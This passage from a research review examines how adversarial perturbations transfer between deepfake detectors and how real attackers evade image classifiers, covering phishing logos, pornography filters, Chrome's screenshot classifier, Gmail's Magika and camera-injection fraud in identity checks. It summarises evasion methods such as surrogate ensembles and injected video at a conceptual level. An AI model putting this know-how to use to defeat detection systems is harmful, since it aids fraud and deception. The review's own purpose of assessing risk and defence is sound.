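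The success rates count every attacked image that the detector misclassified, including those it would have misclassified without the attack. The paper does not give the error rate before the attack, but the AUCs allow a rough estimate. If the scores of real and fake images follow bell curves of equal width, the average AUC of 79.8% on Celeb-DF corresponds to an error rate of about 28% at the best threshold, and the AUC of 95.4% on FaceForensics++ corresponds to about 12%. Assuming that the images misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, PGD fooled a different model on about 88% of the FaceForensics++ images that the model had classified correctly before the attack, but only about 54% of those from Celeb-DF. The same calculation for Celeb-DF gives about 30% for FGSM and 33% for FPBA.

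The paper also does not explain why its attack on the known model succeeded on only 65.1% of Celeb-DF images, compared with 99.6% of images from another collection. The two rates should be close, because the paper's formula for the known model uses the same model as surrogate and target, which makes this a white-box attack. The attack may have pushed each image away from the detector's initial classification instead of the true label, which would have corrected the detector's mistakes. If so, PGD may have fooled a different model on as many as 92% of the Celeb-DF images that model had classified correctly, rather than 54%.

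The surrogates and targets were all trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images came from elsewhere. The drop, whatever its cause, therefore does not measure how much less effective attacks are when attackers lack the target's training data. This design cannot establish Serrano and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker doesn't need access to the defender's data distribution.

The benchmark, which also tests adversarial training, adapts a framework that Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) developed for ordinary image classifiers in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. They had tried to test large technology companies' models and realised that they did not know how to train a suitable surrogate. For three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they collected separate sets of pictures from Google and Bing so that the surrogate and the target could learn from different data. They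 found that attacks transferred less well when the two models differed in data source, network design or class balance (the proportion of training images in each class).

Serrano and colleagues kept the classes balanced, so they did not test the effect of class balance. Class balance could matter for a platform's detector, because an outsider has no obvious way to find out what share of its training images were fake.

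### Which similarities between models matter

For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. In pretraining, each network learned to recognise either everyday objects or faces before it learned to detect fakes. Four of the training sets each covered one kind of manipulation (face swaps, transferred expressions, wholly synthetic faces or edited faces), and the fifth combined all four.

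Each of 60 detectors served in turn as the surrogate. For each one, 2,000 manipulated images were altered to fool it, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and then tested on the other 59. The first attack, AutoAttack, is a standard combination of several methods. The second, CW-EOT, calculates the perturbation on slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image, much like the robust attack by Neekhara and colleagues. Both attacks fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time, but on other detectors AutoAttack succeeded on only 7.2% of images on average and CW-EOT on 19.5%. These rates exclude fakes that the target had missed before the attack.

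The pairs differed greatly, which the averages do not show. The table shows how many percentage points each similarity added to the success rate when the other measured characteristics stayed the same.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

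The effect of pretraining is the most worrying for a company that fine-tunes a public model, because an attacker can start from the same model. Mamede and colleagues suggest that training a pretrained network to detect fakes does not erase its existing sensitivities.

The 89.8% in the Thales benchmark is higher than these low averages partly because its five detectors shared their training data and the benchmark counted images that they would have misclassified anyway. Its PGD attack also took only four steps, which may have kept it from overfitting to the surrogate. These differences may not explain the whole gap, since even detectors that shared training data averaged only 21% to 37% under CW-EOT.

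Mamede and colleagues also calculated an upper bound by counting the images for which a perturbation from any suitable surrogate would fool the target. The average was 96.4% of images when they allowed all 59 other detectors and both attacks. It was still 64.5% when they excluded surrogates that had the target's network design or whose training data covered all of the target's.

That second figure is for an attacker who can choose the best of 60 or 80 versions of each image, depending on the target. An attacker who receives no answers from the detector cannot know which version to use, and uploading them all may attract attention. If any convincing fake will do, it is also much easier to upload different unaltered ones. Carlini and Farid point out that if a detector catches 90% of fakes, one will get through after ten attempts on average.

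### Detectors built on large pretrained models

Many newer detectors add a small classifier to a large pretrained network, such as CLIP or DINOv2. The *RAID* experiments show how much an attacker can gain by using a surrogate built on the same network as the target. At a limit of 16/255, perturbations made for one of three CLIP-based detectors lowered the AUC of the other two by 78% to 95%, but lowered the AUCs of two convolutional detectors by no more than 5.5%. Perturbations made for one convolutional detector lowered the other's AUC by 93% in one direction and 99% in the other.

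An attacker who does not know the target's design can calculate a perturbation on several surrogates at once. The RAID researchers minimised detection across an ensemble by maximising the average error of M detectors:

maximise (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_M) / M, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L₁ to L_M are the errors of the individual detectors on the perturbed image. When the researchers used six of their seven detectors to attack the seventh, its AUC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, whatever its design. But four of the seven shared a training set, which probably made the attacks easier.

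The researchers then used all seven to make a public collection of attacked images and tested it on nine other detectors. The table gives the AUCs of eight of them, also at 16/255. (The ninth was a variant of the DINOv2 detector, with nearly the same result.)

| Detector | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with a simple classifier | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| ViT-Tiny with a simple classifier | 0.82 | 0.70 |
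| CoDE with a simple classifier | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 |

Only OmniAID and DDA collapsed. DINOv2's AUC fell by about 15%, which is within the range of drops that random noise caused in the seven original detectors. The calculated perturbation may therefore have done little more than noise would have. The researchers also perturbed the real images to make them look fake, so an attacker who perturbs only fakes would probably lower the AUC less.

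*RAID* reports these relative drops in AUC as attack success rates. The 81% success rate for OmniAID therefore does not mean that 81% of the fakes passed as real.

Another experiment also suggests that DINOv2 is resistant. In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), an attack called SIAA succeeded about 56% of the time when transferred between detectors built on CLIP and Swin, another pretrained network. Perturbations made for those two detectors succeeded only 8% to 10% of the time against a detector built on DINOv2. Perturbations made for the DINOv2 detector succeeded 31% of the time against CLIP and 28% against Swin.

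DINOv2's advantage may only come from having less in common with the usual surrogates. If so, the advantage would shrink once attackers used DINOv2 as a surrogate, which they easily can because it is public.

*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) found a similar imbalance between two other detectors, D³ and RINE. When attacks made for one detector were tested on the other, the second detector still caught 16.8% of fakes in one direction and 47.8% in the reverse. A single transfer rate can be misleading unless it is clear which detector was the surrogate. Attacks on reconstruction-based detectors also transferred unevenly in studies by Demchenko and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues.

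The highest success rates come from a narrower test. *MS-GAGA*, from October 2025, reports that its attack fooled a ResNet-50 detector on 99.6% of fakes and a DenseNet-121 detector on 98.8%. Both had caught every fake before the attack. Both are convolutional networks of similar design, and the attack on each used the other and two more convolutional networks as surrogates. The researchers acknowledge that they have shown transfer only between similar designs.

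MS-GAGA makes two candidate images and uses the target detector's output to help choose between them, so it is not purely a transfer attack. That selection had little effect on the result, since one of the two methods reached 98.2% and 97.6% alone. It matters more that the attack visibly changes the image. It also adjusts contrast and brightness and adds a noise pattern, which the researchers describe as key to reaching 99%. The attacked images had an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.69, where 1 means identical. In *RAID*, similarity was 0.85 for perturbations of 8/255 and 0.63 for 16/255.

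Some new detectors do better against transferred images. Wang and colleagues tested their own detector, DTS-Det, on the *RAID* collection. Its accuracy was 94.1% on clean images and 88.1%, 78.4% and 81.6% at perturbation limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The accuracy of UnivFD, an older CLIP-based detector, fell from 76.9% on clean images to 52.1% at 16/255. DTS-Det uses the pretrained networks SigLIP2 and DINOv3, but a simpler detector that combined the same two did much worse, so the choice of networks doesn't fully explain DTS-Det's results.

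The comparison favours DTS-Det, because a retrained version of UnivFD was one of the surrogates used to create the *RAID* images. The accuracy figures also cover equal numbers of fake and real images. If the real images were unperturbed and DTS-Det classified 94% of them correctly, it detected only about 63% of the attacked fakes at 16/255.

Nobody designed the *RAID* images to target DTS-Det, although Wang and colleagues call these attacks adaptive. An attacker who knew DTS-Det's published design could train a surrogate with the same pretrained networks. *RAID* treats its collection as a test that can show a detector isn't robust but can't prove that it is.

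### Compression and resizing after the attack

Most of these experiments gave the target the attacked image as it was, without the processing that platforms apply.

| Study | Processing |
|---|---|
| Carlini and Farid | None reported in the transfer test |
| Neekhara and colleagues | Shifts, resizing and noise while calculating the attack, but no reported test on recompressed videos |
| Serrano and colleagues, including their test of FPBA | None; they leave compression to future work |
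| Mamede and colleagues | Slight rotation, shifts, rescaling and noise while calculating CW-EOT, but none afterwards in the main results |
| *RAID* | None; the researchers saved the images as PNG files to test the worst case |
| *MS-GAGA* | Resizing and compression of about half the images before the attack, but none reported afterwards |
| Wang and colleagues | Compression and resizing of unattacked images only |

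*TIGA* (2026) is an exception and tests several attacks after blurring, added noise, JPEG compression and resizing. The results varied widely with the kind and strength of processing. TIGA's own attack intervenes while the generator is making the picture instead of adding a perturbation afterwards. According to the paper, this attack transfers more consistently because it changes properties of the content itself, whereas added perturbations tend to exploit low-level statistics of the detector they were made for.

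Compression probably weakens transferred perturbations. *RAID* avoided processing images partly because it could reduce transfer, and *MS-GAGA* notes that transfer attacks often lose strength when social media re-encode an image. The basic attack by Hussain and colleagues lost much of its effect after compression, even with full knowledge of XceptionNet. A transferred perturbation usually has a weaker effect on the target, so a smaller reduction is enough to make it fail.

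However, calculating a perturbation on many altered copies of an image helped the perturbation survive compression in that experiment and transfer between detectors in the one by Neekhara and colleagues. An attacker who uses this method to prepare for an unknown detector may therefore get some resistance to compression as well. Compression also weakens the evidence of forgery. Carlini and Farid estimate that ordinary laundering often lowers the true positive rate by more than ten percentage points, even without an attack.

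An attack's success also depends on whether the platform runs the detector before or after compressing the image. If the detector runs on the original upload, compression offers no protection, and the unprocessed images in these experiments are a fair test. If it runs only on the compressed copy, the published transfer rates are probably too high for attacks that don't account for compression.

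## Attacks on systems in use

Laboratory experiments have shown that calculated perturbations can defeat most deepfake detectors, but not whether anyone uses such perturbations outside the laboratory. Evidence about systems in use comes from traces left by criminals and from researchers who attack live products. These two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse because both end up in the same lists of "real-world" attacks.

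MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, labels each record in ATLAS, its public collection of attacks on AI systems, as an incident or an exercise. Of the records numbered 1 to 16, eleven are exercises and five are incidents. Only one of the incidents, a fraud against a tax office in Shanghai, was an evasion attack. The others were the poisoning of the chatbot Tay, a suspicious flood of ransomware variants on a virus-sharing site, a compromised software package and a security lapse at a facial recognition company. Researchers discovered that lapse, so a record labelled an incident doesn't necessarily involve a criminal.

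### Advertisements that evade pornography filters

Chinese social media platforms prohibit and remove pornographic images, so people who advertise pornography there have a reason to evade image classifiers. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined just over four million images collected from the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo between March and August 2018. It found 4,353 pornographic advertisements that at least one of four widely used filters failed to recognise.

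They found these images with Malèna, a tool they built. It discards pictures without text or a QR code, since an advertisement has to tell customers where to go. It then locates each person in the picture and classifies that region separately, which works because the advertiser has to leave something clear enough to attract buyers. Finally, it runs the filters from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai and keeps the picture if any of them fails to flag it.

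In a test on 500 hand-labelled images, 91% of those that Malèna flagged were genuine cases. That figure cannot have held for the full collection of four million images. Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 test images that were not genuine cases, and at that rate it would have flagged about 340,000 images in the full collection. Yuan and colleagues call the images they found "confirmed", so people presumably checked them.

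| What the advertiser did to the picture | Share of the 4,353 images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covered parts of it | 34.8% |
| Rotated it | 24.9% |
| Blurred it | 19.0% |
| Changed the colours, for example to greyscale | 3.7% |
| Added a texture such as brickwork | 3.0% |
| Made it semi-transparent or laid it over another picture | 1.0% |

Some images combined several techniques, and 816 used at least three. All of these changes are easy to see, yet Yahoo's filter recognised only 40% of the images, Baidu's 36%, Google's 30% and Clarifai's 29%. More than a third of the images got past all four filters. Malèna had already dropped every picture that all four recognised, so these rates do not measure the filters' general accuracy.

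Yuan and colleagues also searched the collection for adversarial examples of the kind studied in laboratories: good-quality pictures with barely visible changes that evaded all four filters. They found none. To check that Malèna could detect such pictures, they generated 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's filter. The filter missed all 200, and Malèna detected 196. They concluded that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of tricks and not on gradients.

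This is fairly strong evidence, because the advertisers had a motive and Yahoo had published its model in 2017, so anyone could have computed gradients on it. But the search would have missed any picture that did not evade all four filters. A perturbation calculated for one model often fails on another, so an advertiser who had attacked only Baidu's filter might have produced a picture that Google's still caught.

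The advertisers seem to have needed no more sophisticated methods because they posted so many variants. In the largest campaign, 1,314 accounts posted 1,325 images, of which 1,238 were versions of a single picture, disguised in different ways. An advertiser working at this scale can lose most of its images and accounts and still have some left. By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted such advertisements, probably relying on users' complaints as well as its image filter.

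A person who posts a deepfake can't alter the image as freely as these advertisers can. Customers will scan the QR code even when part of the picture is visibly covered with noise, but a fake press photograph with the same noise would convince few people. Blur would suit a deepfake better, because many genuine photographs are blurry and blurring weakens the traces that detectors rely on.

### Phishing pages with altered logos

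A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or web service to steal passwords, so, like a deepfake, it has to look genuine. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied how such pages evade a detector in commercial use. The idea came from a research seminar in July 2022, where several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". The seminar had opened with the survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues.

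Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no evidence of an incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing pages. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which human experts had to review.

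The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The detector failed to generalise to them, which need not involve deliberate evasion. The researchers then looked at a small subset of the remaining pages. The website of *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. MITRE's record of the case, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, gives counts of the tricks the pages' makers used.

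The most common tricks were a different style for the company's name (25), a blurred logo (23) and a cropped one (20). Attackers also left out the name (16) or the picture in the logo (13), or stretched the logo (11). The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so some pages presumably combined several. These tricks require no knowledge of the model, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that such techniques are decades old.

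It is less clear whether the pages reached anyone. According to MITRE, they evaded the model that detects imitations of known brands, but other components of the system flagged them. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, studied pages that had evaded a commercial detector of this kind and write that users did see them. The two accounts may concern different pages. They may also both be correct but describe different parts of a system, since the company in the second study combined its image-based detector with other defences.

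The detector that Draganovic and colleagues describe compares each page with the websites of the brands it protects and calculates a confidence score for whether the page imitates one of them. It labels pages with high scores as phishing and those with low scores as harmless, and queues the rest for a security analyst. The company gave the researchers hundreds of pages from this queue that analysts had identified as phishing.

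To find out whether such pages fool people as well as software, the researchers showed 126 volunteers 18 of them and two genuine pages. Without mentioning phishing, they asked the volunteers to rate from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) whether each screenshot showed a popular brand's page. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five about 4.5. Volunteers who knew a brand were slightly easier to deceive than those who did not. IT experts did no better than other people at first, but became more suspicious later.

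These results probably overstate the danger of a typical evasive page. Most of the pages the company supplied were crude, but the researchers deliberately included some of the best and showed them first. The volunteers also judged screenshots without the context of a real visit. Still, some pages both evaded a modern classifier and looked convincing, even though apparently no one had calculated how to keep the changes invisible.

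### Researchers' attacks on live products

Yuan and colleagues also tested two of the pornography filters directly, Google's cloud service and Yahoo's published model. They applied five kinds of distortion, at four strengths each, to 250 undisguised pictures and submitted the results to both filters. With the originals, this made 5,250 images.

Even a low level of noise lowered both filters' scores, and adding more noise lowered them only slightly further. Blur and transparency had to be stronger to lower the scores. Google's service withstood them better than Yahoo's model did, but was more sensitive to noise. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees hardly affected either filter, but rotating it by an oblique angle did, perhaps because the training data contained few pictures at such angles. Green pictures were the hardest to recognise and red ones the easiest, which suggests that both filters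 used skin colour as a cue.

These distortions were closer to laundering than to adversarial perturbations, although most were strong enough for a viewer to notice. The test therefore shows that a commercial image service could fail under crude changes in 2018, but it provides no evidence about how the service would have performed under subtle ones.

Other researchers have attacked products by imitating them. MITRE lists an exercise in which a security company's staff trained a copy of ProofPoint's email filter and used it to write messages that the real filter let through. In another, researchers at Berkeley copied commercial translation services and found inputs that made both the copies and the originals mistranslate. Both exercises involved text, but they show that copies can be used to attack live products as well as other laboratory models. In 2020, MITRE's own team carried out a physical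 attack on a commercial face identification service to try to make it give a particular wrong answer. Microsoft staff also tried to make a new product misclassify an image by using software to alter the image repeatedly.

**Chrome's phishing protection.** *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a calculated attack on an image classifier with an enormous number of users. Chrome checks a page in three stages. It looks up the address in a list of known phishing pages, scores the page's address, code and wording with a simple classifier, then runs an image classifier on a screenshot. The image classifier shrinks the screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels and calculates one score for harmless pages and 18 for phishing. The 18 phishing scores probably correspond to companies that phishers often imitate.

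This classifier runs on the user's own computer, so anyone who has the browser can get the model. Miao and colleagues extracted it from Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome. The model was in a compact format that does not support computing gradients, so they rebuilt it in one that does, which gave them white-box access. They then calculated a perturbation for the small version of a screenshot and worked out how the full-size page had to look to produce the perturbed small version. The paper leaves out sensitive details of the method.

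The researchers tested the attack on 135 real phishing pages, selected because the image classifier recognised them. After the changes, the classifier missed all of them. This result measures the effect of the attack, not how often the classifier fails without one. The researchers judged that ordinary users would find the changes hard to notice. With two lightweight defences, the classifier recognised most of the altered pages again.

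A real phisher would also have to get past the other two stages. A new address is not yet on the list. An evasion technique that researchers had published against an earlier version of Chrome's protection still worked on the second stage, so publishing an attack evidently does not always lead the vendor to fix the weakness.

**Gmail's malware detection.** Google did respond to a more recent attack, which used files instead of images. For *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues worked with Gmail's engineers to attack its defences against malicious attachments. Running every advanced scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify each file's type and send it to a suitable scanner. If Magika misidentifies a document, the wrong scanner examines it and may miss any malware in it.

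Gmail was using the same parameters as Magika, a model Google had published. By changing only 13 bytes of a file, the researchers made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases. They also confirmed with test samples that such files could get through the whole system. Against the defence they developed, even an attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has deployed this defence.

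In both attacks on Google's products, the researchers could study the model on their own computers, as attackers can with a published deepfake detector. Neither attack is evidence that criminals have used the method.

### Deepfakes and identity checks

Banks and public offices often ask applicants to prove their identity by showing their face to a phone's camera. Face recognition software compares the face with an identity document or stored photograph, and a liveness check is meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. Both are supposed to stop someone from using a picture or video of somebody else, though neither is quite the same as a deepfake detector. The table lists four cases from MITRE's collection and how the attackers got around the check in each.

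| Case | Type of evidence | How it got around the check |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office, from 2018 | Fraud | Generated video in place of the camera's picture |
| ID.me, United States, 2020–2021 | Fraud | A wig, with no generated images |
| ProKYC, reported in 2024 | Tool on sale to criminals | Generated documents and selfie videos |
| iProov, 2024 | Test by a security team | Face-swapped video in place of the camera's picture |

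In the MITRE records, none of these cases is attributed to a calculated perturbation, to laundering, or to a generator too new for a detector to recognise.

In the Shanghai case, two people bought personal details and high-quality face photographs on a black market. According to a copy of the record in PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, they used software to turn the photographs into videos with details such as blinking eyes. They then presented the videos to the tax system's face recognition service through an application that took the place of the camera. After gaining access, they sent invoices through a fake company and collected $77 million. The Chinese payments company Ant Group reported the case to MITRE, but the attacked system belonged to the city's tax office.

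A MITRE fact sheet calls this an "adversarial attack". The term fits in a broad sense, since the fraudsters set out to deceive a model, but the record does not describe a calculated perturbation, which is what the term often means in research on image classifiers. The fraudsters exploited the system's assumption that the video came from a camera.

In the ID.me case, a man obtained forged driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs. He wore the matching wig for each selfie, and the software correctly matched the two faces. Even a perfect deepfake detector would not have stopped him, because the selfies were genuine. He filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits in California and received at least $3.4 million before the authorities caught him.

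Researchers at the security company Cato Networks found a tool called ProKYC on sale to criminals. (KYC stands for "know your customer", the rules that require financial companies to verify identities.) The tool generates identity documents and matching selfie videos for opening accounts at businesses such as cryptocurrency exchanges. MITRE labels the case an incident, but its record describes how a buyer could use the tool and names no victim. The case is good evidence of demand for such tools but weaker evidence that they work.

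The fourth case is a demonstration by iProov, a company that sells identity verification. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that iProov's team used widely available face-swapping tools to pass liveness checks in a test environment and complete verification under a false identity. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* explains that the attack bypasses the physical camera by replacing the live video in software. iProov has a commercial interest in drawing attention to this threat, but the Shanghai fraud shows that criminals had used the same basic method years earlier.

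An attacker who replaces the camera's picture with generated video does not have to hold a screen up to a lens, which can leave telltale reflections and patterns. The attacker also controls the exact pixel values that enter the system, which a calculated perturbation requires. A deepfake detector would still receive the generated frames, so replacing the picture does not in itself hide the fake. But if a detector began to catch the unaltered video, the attacker could add a perturbation. The perturbation would still have to survive compression, and the attacker would need a good enough surrogate model to calculate it.

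### Why calculated perturbations could go unnoticed

None of the criminal cases described here involved a confirmed calculated perturbation. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were "very few cases" of real adversaries using gradients to do harm on a production system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade network intrusion detection. That claim comes from earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so it is not an independent finding.

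Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious in their presentation slides than in the title of their work, with good reason. At the end of the slides, they ask again whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The 9,000 phishing samples all came from cases where the detector's result was uncertain. They may well include attacks that aim for the smallest change. But an attack that lowers the score as far as possible would make the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so nobody would have a reason to look at it. A sample of uncertain cases therefore tends to include the clumsier attacks and miss the most effective ones.

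The AI Incident Database, like the practitioner surveys, can include only attacks that somebody has noticed and reported.

Yuan and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty because Malèna searched for pornography without relying on the filters' results. Doing the same for deepfakes would be much harder, because people often cannot recognise a good deepfake, whereas anyone can see that a picture is pornographic even if a filter has passed it. A researcher looking for perturbed deepfakes on a platform would first need another way to tell which pictures were fake, such as a watermark, a confession or the original file.

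Evidence of an attack on a detector may be lost even after the fake has been identified. If a platform runs its detector on the original upload but keeps only a compressed copy, compression may have removed the perturbation. An investigator who reruns the detector on that copy might then get the right answer and not know why it failed the first time. A perturbation that survives can look like ordinary noise, and without the unaltered image it is hard to prove that someone calculated it to fool the detector.

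Attacks could be happening unseen for these reasons, but that does not make it likely that they are common. Criminals have left plenty of evidence of simpler methods, so it would be odd if they also used gradient-based attacks without leaving any.

### Whether there is a plausible attacker

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) questions whether most organisations need to worry about adversarial attacks at all. Raff et al. point to how little evidence there is of attacks in practice, and put "real-world" in quotation marks when they refer to the best-known cases. They argue that a successful demonstration matters to a company only if somebody is likely to carry out the attack against it. They therefore sort attacks by how much the attacker would have to know, whether the attack is practical, and whether ordinary precautions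 would stop it.

Much of the evidence suggests that criminals have little need for adversarial attacks. MITRE's early records of attacks on machine-learning systems are mostly exercises in which the only proven attacker is a researcher, and the criminals in the other cases had easier methods. People who make deepfakes also have an easier method, since they can generate another fake if one is caught.

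Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose inner workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so a criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method. Research papers usually count queries and computing time but not the attacker's working hours.

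Raff and colleagues support their argument with a simple cost model. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy it would lose if its developers made it robust. An ordinary error costs c, and an error caused by an attack costs k times as much. (Raff and colleagues use separate symbols for the two costs.) They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes errors at the same rate on attacks as on everything else. The expected costs per input are then

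ordinary model: c(1 − p)(1 − A) + kcp

robust model: c(1 − p + kp)(1 − A + z)

Setting the two equal gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, k is 1 and this reduces to z = pA. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model is then worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, which is less than one percentage point below the ordinary model's. Raff and colleagues then add the cost of training the robust model, which makes it even less attractive.

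The result depends heavily on k and p. In the same example, if a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss rises from 0.95 to 8.7 percentage points. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, as might happen on a large platform, and both errors do equal harm, the loss must stay below 0.01 percentage points. At that rate, a loss of 8.6 points would be justified only if a successful attack did about a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary error. A fake that starts a panic could conceivably do that much harm, but most pictures in a social media feed could not.

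Raff and colleagues accept that attacks can cost far more than ordinary errors, and give the example of a borrower who moves the money out of reach of the courts. They also name fraud, malware and intrusion detection as fields where the risk is particularly relevant. Deepfake detection is similar to these fields, so the operator of a deepfake detector is not the average organisation for which they wrote their general advice.

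Estimating p from past attacks can also be misleading, because attackers choose the easiest method that works. The share of calculated perturbations therefore depends on how well the detector handles other methods. As long as an altered logo or a new generator is enough to fool the detector, p will be close to zero. If detectors improve against those, some attackers will have a reason to switch to calculated perturbations, and past attacks will be a poor guide to p.

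Nasr and colleagues agree that using gradients is rarely the easiest way to cause harm, but argue that it is in the attack on Gmail, because disguising malware from a specialised scanner is laborious and changing a few bytes to mislead Magika is much simpler. A deepfake detector could create a similar incentive if it reliably caught processed copies and the output of new generators but remained vulnerable to perturbations.

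Raff and colleagues are probably right that few criminals would work out gradients themselves, but one skilled person could supply many others with a universal pattern like the one Neekhara and colleagues made. Buyers of ProKYC, similarly, do not need to know how to build a video generator. An attack on a detector is therefore plausible if one person can calculate the pattern and others will buy it.

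## What evasion does to the meaning of a detector's verdict

Defeating a detector in the laboratory does not by itself show that people should stop using it, because a dating site, a newsroom and a court need different things from a detector and face forgers who work under different constraints.

### Forgers who can simply try again

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that most research on adversarial examples gives the attacker an artificial task, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Real attackers often choose their own image, and Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case in which the altered image had to be indistinguishable from the original. People who see a fake portrait, for example, have never seen the unperturbed version, so the portrait only has to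 look like a photograph.

The simplest attack they describe involves no perturbation at all. The attacker submits ordinary images and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Carlini and Farid apply this to the student behind Andrew Walz, who did not need that particular face, since any convincing portrait would have done. If a detector catches a share r of fakes, the average number of uploads until one passes is

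1 / (1 − r)

If a detector catches 90% of forged uploads, a forger would need ten attempts on average to get one past it. Just over half of forgers would succeed within seven uploads, and about a third would still be trying after ten.

Some detectors are even easier to evade. Sarwar (2026), in *Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos*, reports a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed more than half of the pictures from Meta's own generator after simple cropping. At that rate, a forger would need fewer than two attempts on average to get a picture past the detector.

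The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. This is doubtful if a forger makes every fake with the same generator. Suppose ten generators each produce a tenth of all fakes, and a detector catches everything from nine of them and nothing from the tenth. It catches 90% of fakes overall, but a forger using the tenth generator succeeds on the first attempt, while the others fail every time until they switch to it.

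The formula also assumes that the attacker can use any image. Gilmer and colleagues cite an old distinction in spam research between a spammer who wants to get anything through the filter and one who needs to deliver a particular message. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person can crop or alter them heavily, but the victim has to stay recognisable. Someone who has submitted a fabricated photograph to a court cannot swap it for another. A detector normally gives the same file the same score every time, so uploading it again doesn't help. The image has a one in ten chance of passing, and if it fails, the forger has to alter it. A calculated perturbation is far more useful to this forger than to the student, because it changes the verdict without changing the content.

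Blocking accounts also makes retrying harder. If a platform closes an account at the first flagged upload, the forger loses nine accounts on average before a fake passes. If it waits until the fifth flagged upload, each account has a 41% chance of getting at least one fake through. The retry argument is therefore strongest for profile pictures on sites where new accounts are easy to create, and much weaker for a bank that locks an applicant out after a few failures.

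Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence against perturbations can help a patient forger. If the defence lowers the catch rate on ordinary fakes from 90% to 80%, it would halve the number of uploads the forger needs to get one through. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, takes a different view in a separate passage, arguing that security also depends on whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Calculated perturbations often meet those conditions better than lucky misses do.

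### What a flag and a pass are worth

A hypothetical platform receives 100,000 images, of which 1% are fakes. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real photographs. At the same false positive rate, Carlini and Farid's strongest perturbations reduced the share of fakes a detector caught to 0.1%, so the table uses that figure for perturbed fakes.

| Share of fakes with a perturbation | Fakes flagged | Photographs flagged | Chance that a flagged image is fake | Chance that a passed image is fake |
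|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% | 0.11% |
| One in ten | 810 | 4,950 | 14.1% | 0.20% |
| Half | 450 | 4,950 | 8.3% | 0.58% |
| All | 1 | 4,950 | 0.02% | 1.05% |

Even without an attack, about 85% of flagged images are genuine. A pass is more useful, since it cuts the chance that an image is fake from 1% to about 0.1%. If every fake carries a perturbation, that chance stays at about 1% after a pass, so the pass provides no information. A flag becomes misleading, because the detector flags genuine photographs at 50 times the rate it flags fakes.

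The last row is a worst case, and nobody has confirmed that criminals use such perturbations. The second row, where one fake in ten carries a perturbation, is more instructive. The reliability of a flag hardly changes, but nearly twice as many fakes pass. An operator who checked only whether flags were correct could easily miss this increase.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, give the general formula for the chance that a flagged image is fake:

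π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

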